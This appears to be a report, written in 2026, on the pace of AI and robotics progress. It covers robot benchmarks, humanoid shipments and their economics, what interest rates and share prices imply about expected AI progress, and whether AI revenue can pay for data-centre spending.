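In each of the first two studies, the model that did best was the one the study introduced. Their tests were also small. *LM-X* gave each policy 20 attempts at each task, and a robot that succeeds 15 times out of 20 could have a true success rate from about 51% to 91%. Laboratories use different robots, rooms and rules, which makes results hard to reproduce, as *X2Real* (2026) points out. The changes in the *WLA³* test were fairly mild. Moving the camera usually hurts these models' performance more than changing the lighting or background does.

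In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, success rates fell below 20% when the object the robot needed was hidden or covered. Five models with different designs failed in much the same ways. The researchers suspect the training data, because all five models learned from the same collection of recordings, in which such situations are rare. If they are right, paying for more varied recordings should help.

Progress has been much faster since September. Playground, a startup that tests robot models, combines many benchmarks into one index. The index measures the odds that each leading model outscores π0, the best model of October 2024, on the same test. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) found that these odds had doubled about every five months for two years, but have doubled about every five weeks since September.

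The two leading policies in the index are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, general-purpose models that control robots by writing code. Both are much better with robots than their coding scores predict, and Playground suspects that their developers trained them specifically to control robots. Models designed only for robots are still improving at the slower pace. Some of the most important spending on robotics may therefore come from money that OpenAI and Anthropic raise for other purposes, which none of the robotics totals include.

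Even so, the best of these models fully completes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115 in model fees, counting failed attempts. On a simulated version of the test, a model from the Chinese company Manifold AI led at the start of December with an average success rate of 36%, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

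Playground calculates that if the pace of improvement since September continued for a year, the best model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks. At the pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster trend is a weak basis for a year-ahead forecast because it covers less than three months and two releases eight days apart account for most of the rise. Even so, the trend makes confident predictions of slow progress hard to defend.

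### The argument about touch

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks companies are collecting the wrong data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, a September 2025 essay, he points out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. He describes an experiment in which a person lit a match in about seven seconds, but took about four times as long after researchers numbed the fingertips, even though the person could still see normally and knew how to light a match. Film of someone folding a shirt doesn't show how hard the fingers press or when the cloth begins to slip, so a model that learns from film has to infer both.

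Brooks also rejects the comparison with language models. AI learned to recognize speech from huge collections of recordings, but engineers had already spent decades working out how to capture sound in a form that keeps what listeners need. Nobody has done that for touch. He expects companies to waste a lot of money on today's humanoids, and successful robots to have wheels instead of legs. Brooks co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

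Supporters of learned control can point to teleoperation. A person can make a robot fold clothes or plug in a cable using only camera images, without touch feedback, so those images may be enough for a model that learns from the operator. Robot makers can also add touch sensors. Two weeks after the essay appeared, Figure announced a humanoid with fingertip sensors that can detect a weight of three grams.

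Results from 2026 count against the strongest version of Brooks's claim. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, but in the next three months the leading policy's odds rose 21-fold. Robots can evidently learn some delicate work without anything like a human hand. But the odds compare one policy with another, so they can rise steeply while robots remain clumsy by human standards. Brooks's argument also matters less for jobs that take little sense of touch, such as carrying crates, than for those that take a great deal, such as cooking and caring for patients.

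### What buyers do with humanoids

To judge whether a robot does useful work, we need to know how many hours it works, how often it fails and whether the buyer orders more. A demonstration shows only that the robot has done a task at least once, and a shipment shows only that someone acquired it.

Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a lower world total of 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров*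 (2026), which brings its nine-month total above 38,000. Its August forecast of over 50,000 for the year now looks cautious.

Few of these robots work in industry. In the first half of the year, more than 60% were used for entertainment, research and producing training data, and another 19% for greeting or serving visitors. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. TechNode reports that industrial and commercial uses make up over 70%, but "commercial" can include a robot that a shopping center rents for a dance show.

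Some people buy robots to produce training data, betting that robots will become useful later. Counting these sales as evidence that the bet is succeeding would be circular.

Most of the growth in humanoid shipments in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). UBTECH, a Chinese maker that had sold mainly to car and electronics factories, shipped about 3,200 humanoids in the quarter, up from about 1,000 in the whole first half. Infox.ru attributes the increase to a new series designed to interact with visitors. Some robots in public places do regular paid work. Galbot's, for instance, have moved from a trial to routine operation in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. In factories and warehouses, most projects are still trials.

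China's government supports the industry but has also warned of a possible bubble. In November 2025 an official of the country's economic planning agency said that more than 150 companies were making humanoids and that a flood of similar products could crowd out research. PureSource News reports that the warning followed delays in finding commercial uses, and that factories can make more humanoids than customers want. State-owned companies placed most of the orders in 2025, perhaps partly to support national policy. Shipments have risen steeply since the warning, but mostly for uses that don't require a robot to do a person's job.

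### Paid work and its cost

The best-documented industrial trials are still small. F-Prime reports that Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, or about one every 50 seconds. A full-time employee works 1,250 hours in about seven months. Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 crates at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Both companies' robots did real work, but they repeated one task in a place prepared for them.

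Companies rarely publish what such work costs. The consultancy Roland Berger (2026) projects that an advanced humanoid will cost $20,000 to $30,000 and about $2 an hour to operate. At $25,000, a robot would have to work for 12,500 hours, or more than six years of full-time shifts, to bring the purchase price alone down to $2 an hour. It also has to do the job reliably. If *r* is the hourly cost of the robot, *m* the hourly cost of running its model, *w* a supervisor's hourly wage, *n* the number of robots each supervisor watches and *s* the robot's output as a share of a person's, then

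cost of one person-hour of work = (*r* + *m* + *w*/*n*) / *s*

Suppose a robot costs $2 an hour and its model costs another $1. The robot works at half a person's speed, and a supervisor who earns $30 an hour watches five such robots. An hour's worth of human work then costs $18, or $66 if each robot needs its own supervisor. Reliability therefore matters far more than the price of the machine, because a robot that rarely fails needs less supervision.

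The most capable models are also expensive to run. Playground's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is $115 for 30 minutes, or about $230 an hour, in model fees alone. That price should fall quickly, as prices have for other uses of AI, but for now the robots that can attempt the widest range of tasks cost much more than the people they might replace.

Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecasts that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking will account for 72% of new humanoids in 2027. In the first half of 2026, factories and warehouses took only 18%. The forecast will come true only if many of today's trials lead to large orders within about a year.

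## What do share prices and interest rates say about expected progress?

A few dozen companies and funds make most of the decisions behind the record spending on AI and robotics. Far more people trade shares and government bonds, including many who think AI is overrated. A startup's valuation comes from the investors who like it most, because those who doubt it can only decline to invest. Traded prices also depend on pessimists, because someone who doubts Nvidia, for example, can sell its shares, or can borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less.

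Traders can also profit by working out what others don't know. In a January 2023 essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish describe how the economist Armen Alchian studied share prices after the US government announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954. Shares in lithium producers had risen 461%, while those in producers of other possible materials had hardly changed. Alchian correctly concluded that the bombs used lithium, a fact the government had kept secret.

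It was easier to find out what the bombs contained than it is to predict how capable AI will be in 2030, because some people already knew what was in the bombs. Traders can pool only their forecasts about AI in 2030, since nobody yet knows what it will be able to do.

### What goes into a share price

A share is a claim on a company's future profits. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and for taking risks. If a company earns the same profit *D* per share every year and the discount rate is *k*, then

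share price = *D* / *k*

In an appendix to their essay, Chow and colleagues call it futile to infer AI forecasts from share prices, partly because they expect advanced AI to raise both profits and the discount rate, which is the return investors require. For example, a share that earns $5 a year is worth $100 if investors require a 5% return. If AI doubled the profit to $10 but raised the required return to 12%, the price would fall to about $83.

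Share prices also depend on who gets the gains. Even if AI made the world much richer, competition could pass most of the benefit to customers, or governments could tax it away. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was a sign of progress, but it lowered US technology share prices. Share indexes reflect the success of OpenAI and Anthropic only through listed part-owners such as Microsoft and Alphabet. If AI killed everyone, shares would be worth nothing, however capable the technology was.

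Some readers of the appendix defended chip companies as an exception. Most of these companies are listed, are hard for new rivals to displace, and gain when demand for computing rises. Comparing their share prices with the rest of the market also removes much of the effect of interest rates. That makes chip shares a reasonable guide to expected chip demand over the next few years. But chip demand, like capital spending, can rise even if AI doesn't get much better.

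### Why fast progress should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates are a better guide than share prices. A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. The US government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so anyone can look up the real rate for the next 10 or 30 years.

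People generally prefer a steady standard of living to being poor now and rich later. If they expected AI to make them much richer in ten years, they would have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If they expected it to kill everyone, they would have little reason to save either. In both cases, borrowers would have to compete for a smaller supply of savings, and real interest rates would rise. In the simplest version of the theory,

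*r* = *ρ* + *x* + *γg*

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience (how much people prefer consuming now to consuming the same amount a year later), *x* is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, and *γ* measures how strongly people dislike uneven consumption over time. Chow and colleagues include *x* in *ρ*, but the argument is easier to follow when the two are separate.

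Suppose impatience is 1% and *γ* is 1. With growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If growth is instead 30%, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that benefits people, the rate is 31%. If growth is 2% but there is a 5% yearly risk of extinction, the rate is 8%.

Investors are never certain, though, and a modest chance of rapid growth has a much smaller effect. Suppose growth might stay at 2% for five years and then jump to 10%. Over 30 years it would average about 8.7%, so the 30-year real rate would be 9.7% if everyone knew the jump was coming. At that rate, a promise of $1 in 30 years is worth about 5.5 cents today, compared with 41 cents at the ordinary rate of 3%. If investors give the jump a 30% chance, the promise is worth

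0.7 × 41 + 0.3 × 5.5 ≈ 30 cents

which corresponds to an interest rate of 4%. A 30% chance of an economic revolution starting in five years therefore adds only one percentage point to the 30-year rate, and a 10% chance adds 0.3 points.

In the detailed model in Chow and colleagues' essay, a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043 raises the 30-year real interest rate from 2.8% to 5.9%, but a 10% chance raises it by only half a percentage point. Whether AI is more likely to enrich people or kill them makes little difference to the rate.

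The essay concludes that markets were "decisively rejecting" the shortest forecasts. One of its examples assumes a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027 and the same yearly chance after that, which would raise the rate by 13 points. Those assumptions make transformative AI about 98% likely within 30 years, so low rates are strong evidence that investors were not close to certain of it in that period, but much weaker evidence that they gave it less than a 20% or 30% chance.

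### Do growth expectations move real rates?

To test the theory, Chow and colleagues used professional forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries, and yields on inflation-linked bonds where they existed. When forecasters raised their estimate of a country's long-term growth by one percentage point, its real interest rate rose by about half a point on average. If the same ratio held for a jump from 2% growth to 30%, real rates would rise by about 15 points, but no country in the data grew nearly that fast.

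Changes in growth forecasts were consistently linked to changes in real rates, but explained at most 10% of their variation. The evidence on fear of death is more indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

The 30-year US real interest rate was 2.75% on March 31, 2026, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview with one of the three researchers. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years and 1.15 percentage points above the 1.6% rate at the end of 2022. A 30% chance of the growth jump in the example would produce a rise of about that size.

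The rise shouldn't be read that way, because rates can go up for more ordinary reasons. Halperin thinks central banks' fight against inflation probably explains most of the increase since the pandemic. He also thinks borrowing for data centers is probably pushing rates up, and mentions a bond of about $27 billion from Meta. When companies want to borrow more and the supply of savings stays the same, they have to offer higher interest, but Meta's lenders need to believe only that it will repay them.

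Halperin still sees no sign that markets confidently expect 30% growth in the next 20 or 30 years. He concedes that a rise to 5% growth, which would be astounding by recent standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates. This matters for forecasts of the next one to five years because AI could become able to do months of skilled work on its own by 2030, but if companies adopt it slowly and growth rises by only a point or two, long-term rates might hardly move.

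### Can investors profit from being right?

Prices reflect what well-informed traders know only if the traders can gain by acting on it. Suppose an investment pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. If its owner will by then be dead or so rich that $100 makes no difference, nobody has much reason to buy it today. A bet on rising interest rates has the same problem, unless other people come to expect transformative AI early enough for the winner to enjoy the money.

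Chow and colleagues argue that rates could well rise before transformative AI arrives. If they rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds would lose about 60% of its value, so betting against the fund could be very profitable. Someone who expects transformative AI soon could also borrow cheaply now and spend the money, which makes sense even if the market never corrects itself.

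Even very rich people can't spend enough to change interest rates worldwide. That would probably take tens of millions of ordinary savers, so interest rates may reflect the general public's expectations more than those of the best-informed investors. People who believe AI is coming and that money will still matter afterwards can bet on interest rates, but many prefer to buy AI shares because they expect a better return.

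Another possibility is that most investors haven't seriously considered such extreme outcomes. In a comment on the appendix by Chow and colleagues, one reader points out that fund managers are paid to choose better investments, not to work out whether clients should stop saving altogether. The essay replies that at least $1 trillion is at stake in the US government bond market alone, which should be enough to make someone look into the question. By now every large investor has thought about AI, though probably more about which shares to buy than about the possibility of 30% growth.

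The gains might also go to a small group. If only a few people expect to become rich, everyone else still has reason to save. Chow and colleagues reply that rich people own most of the assets, so their choices affect prices more, and that the whole economy could not grow by 30% a year without broad benefits. But the people who get rich from AI shares may not be the ones who buy government bonds, which weakens the first reply.

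Maresca develops this objection into a full model. According to the paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. AI makes owners of risky assets wealthier, while people who depend on wages may become poorer and want safe savings. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If the economy would respond roughly this way, low interest rates are not evidence against fast progress.

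Uncertainty can lower rates too, because people save more when they are less sure of their future income. Chow and colleagues account for this in a longer version of the formula, which subtracts half of *γ*² times the variance of growth. With *γ* at 2, one extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by two points. If the standard deviation of growth also rose from almost zero to 10 percentage points, it would cancel that increase.

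### What bonds do when new models come out

An event study measures how prices change around a particular kind of news. The July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) applies this method to 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, Andrews and Farboodi measured the change in US government bond yields (the interest rates that investors earn by buying the bonds at current prices) from 15 or 30 trading days before the release to the same number of trading days after it.

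They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. They counted a release as good news about the speed of progress if the median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around the release, and as bad news if it moved later.

Yields fell around AI model releases, with some long-term yields dropping by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and staying lower for about six weeks. Under the simple theory, yields should rise on good news about AI if investors expect faster AI progress to bring much faster growth. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

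To see whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi picked 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as there were releases. The p-values in the table show how often changes this large would occur if releases had no effect and their timing within each year were random. They account for the number of bonds tested.

| Releases | Number | p-value, 15 days each side | p-value, 30 days each side |
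|---|---|---|---|
| All | 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| Good news about speed | 17 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Bad news about speed | 13 | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The result for good news held in several checks, such as controlling for economic news, but it became insignificant when Andrews and Farboodi left out certain sets of two or three releases. A second test, which allows for labs reacting to one another's releases, gave weaker results. There are also few quiet periods for comparison, because every trading day in 2025 was within 30 trading days of at least one of the sample's 16 release dates that year. The study is fair evidence that bond investors respond to AI news, but it would take more releases to be confident.

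There is much less agreement about what the response means. The first version of the study covered 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan, and Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question "No". On that reading, new models made investors less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction. But in Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, lower growth expectations could explain the result only if each release had cut expected yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that would add up to 1.5 points, most of a rich country's normal yearly growth. Investors seem unlikely to have become that pessimistic while putting record sums into AI.

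Maresca's explanation avoids this problem, and so does one from the economist Ricardo Caballero. In Caballero's model, an AI boom enriches people who are already wealthy. They save much of their gains, and the extra savings push interest rates down.

Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, look instead at the government's budget. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises much more than spending, so the government can repay its debts more easily. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of productivity growth a year would make existing US debt worth $1.3 trillion more and lower yields by about 0.7 points. The 10-year yield fell by 0.09 points around the releases they examined, which would require only about 0.013 points of extra growth. Such a small change is far more plausible than investors becoming much less hopeful. But if investors had come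 to see US debt as safer, insurance against a US default should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in its price.

The investment firm PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?* combines the budget explanation with greater caution among savers. Uncertainty plays little role in Andrews and Farboodi's model, though that result depends on strong assumptions. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed AI models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download. A satisfactory explanation would have to account for both movements, which a general loss of faith in AI doesn't do.

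The event study also weakens the original argument from interest rates. If good news about AI lowers yields, for whatever reason, low yields can't show that investors expect slow progress. Share prices don't settle what investors expect either, because the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and Nvidia's shares both moved much the same around releases as around random dates.

### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

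On November 5, 2026, the S&P 500 fell by 4.4%. The technology-heavy Nasdaq entered a correction, meaning a fall of at least 10% from its recent peak. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) linked the fall to the midterm elections, in which voters had backed limits on data centers. By early December the S&P 500 was also in a correction and had lost its gains for the year, according to *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction* (Faridi, 2026).

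Measured capabilities were rising at the same time. Anthropic released its record-setting Claude Fable 5.2 four days after the November 5 fall, and METR published its update on time horizons on November 20. Neither event stopped the decline. If investors had mainly feared that models would stop improving, we would expect such strong evidence to the contrary to bring at least some recovery.

News reports from November 5 describe other worries. CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported that the Democrats' victories could lead governments to force pauses in data center construction. Fitzgerald (2026), in *AI fears overtake Democratic sweep as Nasdaq enters correction territory*, reported that investors expected more regulation and more congressional oversight. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also mentioned financing,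 construction delays and doubts about the returns on AI spending.

The companies whose shares fell most depend on data center construction. During the day, Nvidia was down 9%, the chip designer AMD 15%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computers, 12%. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. That is a sign of doubt about whether the heavily indebted company can pay its lenders, which is a separate question from whether AI will improve.

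Share prices can fall sharply even when expectations change little. If investors want a return of 10% a year and a construction pause delays all of a company's profits by one year, its shares lose about 9% of their value (1 − 1/1.1). Raising the required return from 10% to 11% has the same effect on a company with steady profits. A pause in the United States would delay only part of Nvidia's sales, so delay alone probably can't explain its fall. A shorter delay combined with a slightly higher required return could explain it, even if investors expected AI to improve as fast as before.

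Nvidia's shares fell another 7.4% on December 4, this time as investors asked whether AI companies could earn enough to cover their infrastructure commitments, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026). The answer depends partly on capability, since better models should attract more customers, but also on prices and competition, because a company can lose money on an excellent product if its rivals sell something similar for less.

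Other share prices could help distinguish between these explanations. If investors had lost faith in AI's abilities, companies whose work AI threatens to replace should have done better than the rest of the market. If they were mainly worried about construction or financing, chip makers and heavily indebted data center companies should have lost the most. The falls on November 5 fit the second pattern, though a loss of faith in AI would have hurt those companies too.

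The sell-off is some evidence about future progress, because investors were partly reacting to a possible shortage of computing power. According to Reuters, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data center capacity due to open in the United States in 2028. If much of that capacity came late, developers would have less computing power for research and training in 2028 and 2029 than they now expect.

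## Can revenue pay for the spending, and what happens to progress if it cannot?

Developers could run short of computing power even without a pause in construction. If customers paid too little, companies would keep losing money on their chips and eventually buy fewer.

People who call AI a bubble may mean that investors have paid too much for AI companies, that the companies will never recover the money they spend on chips and data centers, or that the technology will disappoint. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

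Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between 1999 and 2001. People who bought at the peak paid too much, but online shopping worked and Amazon's spending on it paid off.

Spending can also lose money even when the technology is excellent and nobody overpaid for shares. Suppose five companies build equally good models and cut prices until they barely cover the cost of electricity. Customers benefit, but the companies never recover what they paid for their chips. Investors who expected this would have paid little for the shares. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* makes the similar point that generative AI might greatly help the economy even if its makers can't earn enough to justify the investment.

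Even if models stop improving next year, revenue could still cover the cost of the chips, because hundreds of millions more people might buy access to existing models.

### What customers pay now

Anthropic and OpenAI get nearly all their revenue from AI, so their accounts are the best guide to what customers will pay for it. The OpenAI figures below come from *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which cites press reports on figures the company gave investors. "Adjusted" results leave out some costs, such as share-based pay.

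| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth from the previous quarter | 47% | almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | about $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |

Anthropic's sales nearly cover its costs. Its unadjusted operating loss was $567 million, but Nolan reports that this included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without those charges, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted margin fell from the second quarter's 19%, mainly because of expensive short-term compute. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million. The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for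 the first nine months of the year, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, which has little to do with whether customers pay enough to cover Anthropic's costs.

OpenAI spends about $2.09 for every dollar it earns. Its margin improved from −150% in the second quarter, but its loss grew because costs rose by about $4.1 billion and revenue by only $3.3 billion. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for the latest quarterly operating loss, which probably includes costs that the adjusted figure leaves out.

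OpenAI also told investors that its annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of September. That was $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Quarterly revenue is safer to use, but even that isn't fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

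The hyperscalers have much larger businesses to draw on, but AI is using up their spare cash. Fitzgerald puts the combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $62.4 billion for the 12 months to September, down 70% from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall came in the latest quarter, when Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow. Alphabet's figure also reflects a European Commission fine and the cost of building up inventory for chip sales.

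A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Alphabet reported a profit of $26.2 billion for the same quarter, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its life. A $60 billion order of servers takes $60 billion of cash now but reduces profit by only $10 billion a year for six years. Profits therefore look best while spending is growing, because most of the cost is deducted in later years.

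Suppose the four companies spend $730 billion this year and split it as Alphabet splits its technical spending, with 65% going to servers and networking equipment that last six years and 35% to data centers that last 20. This year's purchases would reduce profits by about $92 billion a year, or $131 billion if the servers and networking equipment lasted only four years.

Their cloud businesses are growing quickly, and Amazon thinks AWS could bring in $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. But much of cloud revenue comes from AI developers, including OpenAI, which pays about half its bills with investors' money. Whether AI can pay for itself therefore depends on how much people outside the industry would need to spend.

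### How much revenue would be enough?

Take the $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects companies to invest in AI worldwide in 2026, divided between servers and data centers as before. If investors want a return of *r* a year on equipment that costs *K* and lasts *n* years, the equipment must bring in

yearly payment = *K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

To earn a 10% return, $650 billion of servers must bring in $149 billion a year for six years, and $350 billion of data centers must bring in $41 billion a year for 20 years. That is $190 billion a year at first, after electricity, salaries, research and other costs. Anthropic spent 58% of its third-quarter revenue on compute and infrastructure, and its suppliers have running costs of their own, so half of what customers pay might be left for the owners of the equipment. Customers would then have to spend about $380 billion a year.

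| Assumption about the servers | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| They last six years | $380 billion |
| They last four years | $490 billion |
| They last three years | $605 billion |
| They last six years, but earn 23% less each year | $570 billion at first, falling to $215 billion |

The last row accounts for competition from newer chips. Computing power per dollar grows by about 30% a year, so the rent on an old chip might fall by about 23% a year (1 − 1/1.3) to stay competitive. Owners would then have to earn most of their money early in a chip's life, so a two-year delay in demand would do much more damage. In 2026, rents rose instead, which benefited those who already owned chips.

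At their third-quarter rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together earn about $108 billion a year. The $380 billion is three and a half times that and covers only one year's investment. Goldman Sachs estimates that by the end of this year, companies will have invested $1.8 trillion in AI since 2022, which would require about $685 billion a year in revenue on the same assumptions. Other companies also earn money from AI, notably Google, Microsoft and Meta, but they don't report most of it separately. Some of it, such as revenue from better-targeted advertising, is hard to measure.

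If companies kept investing $1 trillion a year for six years, they would need about $2.3 trillion a year from customers, or roughly 2% of the world economy. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) estimates that supporting $500 billion a year of data centers would take $2 trillion in revenue, while the formula used here gives $1.1 trillion. The two estimates would agree if the formula assumed that 29% of revenue, rather than half, was left to pay for the equipment. Nobody knows the right share for the whole industry, so all such estimates are rough.

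Today's revenue is clearly too low to pay for the equipment, which is normal when most of the equipment is new or not yet running. If AI revenue tripled in the next year and doubled in the year after, it could cover what companies have spent so far. Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI is now growing faster than that, at nearly 50% a quarter, but Anthropic's quarterly growth has fallen from 144%, so a forecast can't simply extend the current rate.

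### Debt and circular deals

The damage from a shortfall depends partly on who paid for the chips. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of servers with $8 billion of debt and $2 billion of its own money. If the servers turn out to be worth 20% less, the shareholders lose their $2 billion. If they are worth 40% less, the lenders lose $2 billion as well. A company that paid with its own profits can wait for demand to catch up, but a borrower has to pay interest in the meantime and may be forced to sell.

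In a circular deal, a supplier invests in its own customer. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a startup, which spends all of it on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and a gross profit of $6 billion. But it has only received its own $10 billion back, so overall it has spent $4 billion in cash and now owns shares in the startup. Those shares may be worth far more than $4 billion if the startup succeeds. If the startup fails, the reported profit was never real, and the chip maker may have expanded to meet demand that wasn't real either.

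*The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes hedge fund manager Doug Kass as saying the industry "is now buying its own revenue in circular fashion". ITPro's *What might cause the 'AI bubble' to burst* quotes the opposite view, that demand for AI infrastructure is "structural, not cyclical". Microsoft's unmet demand and this year's higher chip rental prices suggest that capacity has sold out, which is the main evidence for that view.

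These facts show that the new data centers are in use. They don't fully answer Kass, because a startup spending its investors' money also fills data centers and pushes up rents. The important figure is how much of the money comes from outside the circle. Even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's $33 billion on Amazon's computers, it would pay for only 30% of its cloud contract with Amazon.

The charge of circularity is therefore fairly weak against Anthropic, whose customers now cover almost all its costs, and stronger against OpenAI, whose customers cover about half. But some of Anthropic's customers are startups that spend venture capital on its models, so its revenue also depends partly on the boom.

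### Railways and fiber

Share prices of British railway companies roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then fell by about two-thirds by 1850. Companies had planned far more lines than the traffic could support, and several often competed for the same route. Many investors were ruined, but Britain's network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850. Passengers and factories benefited from the new lines, many of which still carry trains.

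Something similar happened with telecoms in the late 1990s. American companies borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, encouraged by a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. It was actually doubling about once a year. The equipment maker Lucent lent its customers money to buy its products, much as AI suppliers now invest in theirs, and lost heavily when customers such as Winstar went bankrupt. Global Crossing and WorldCom, which owned huge networks, went bankrupt in 2002. New owners later used the fiber already in the ground to carry video and cloud services cheaply.

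In both cases, investors lost money on a technology that worked, which seems to be common. *The AI Boom Is Bound to Bust* cites a study of 51 innovations from the 19th and 20th centuries, of which 37 led to bubbles. The count depends on which innovations the study included, but because the list is of important technologies, it at least shows that technologies of lasting use often lead to bubbles.

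Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 1.8% of US GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, and says that investment in comparable earlier technologies peaked at 2% to 5%. By that measure the AI boom is not unusually large, but investors could still lose money on it.

AI infrastructure does not stay useful for as long as track or fiber. An owner could leave fiber unused for five years and lose little. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by 30% a year, a chip that sits idle for five years will compete with chips that do 3.7 times as much for the same price. Its output may then be worth less than the electricity it uses. Data center buildings and power connections will last longer, but they are the smaller part of the cost.

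Research keeps its value better than chips do. Developers can copy a trained model at almost no cost, and a published method stays available after its inventor goes bankrupt. If a crash came in 2027, the world would still have that year's best models and methods, and could use the chips that produced them for several more years.

### From slower compute growth to slower progress

The most explicit attempt to estimate the effect of a slowdown comes from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They assume that effective compute (the algorithmic gain *A* times training compute *C*) alone determines the time horizon *H*:

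*H* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

where *F* is some increasing function. They then assume that better algorithms come from experiments, and that compute is the only thing that limits experiments. If *E* is the compute used for experiments,

growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

A larger *λ* means that extra experiments help more. A larger *β* means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. To keep algorithms improving at a steady rate, a developer therefore has to keep increasing its experiments. In the long run,

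growth rate of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *E*

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. The result is

growth rate of *H* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of research compute

where *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues argue that *γ* must have been roughly constant, because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025.

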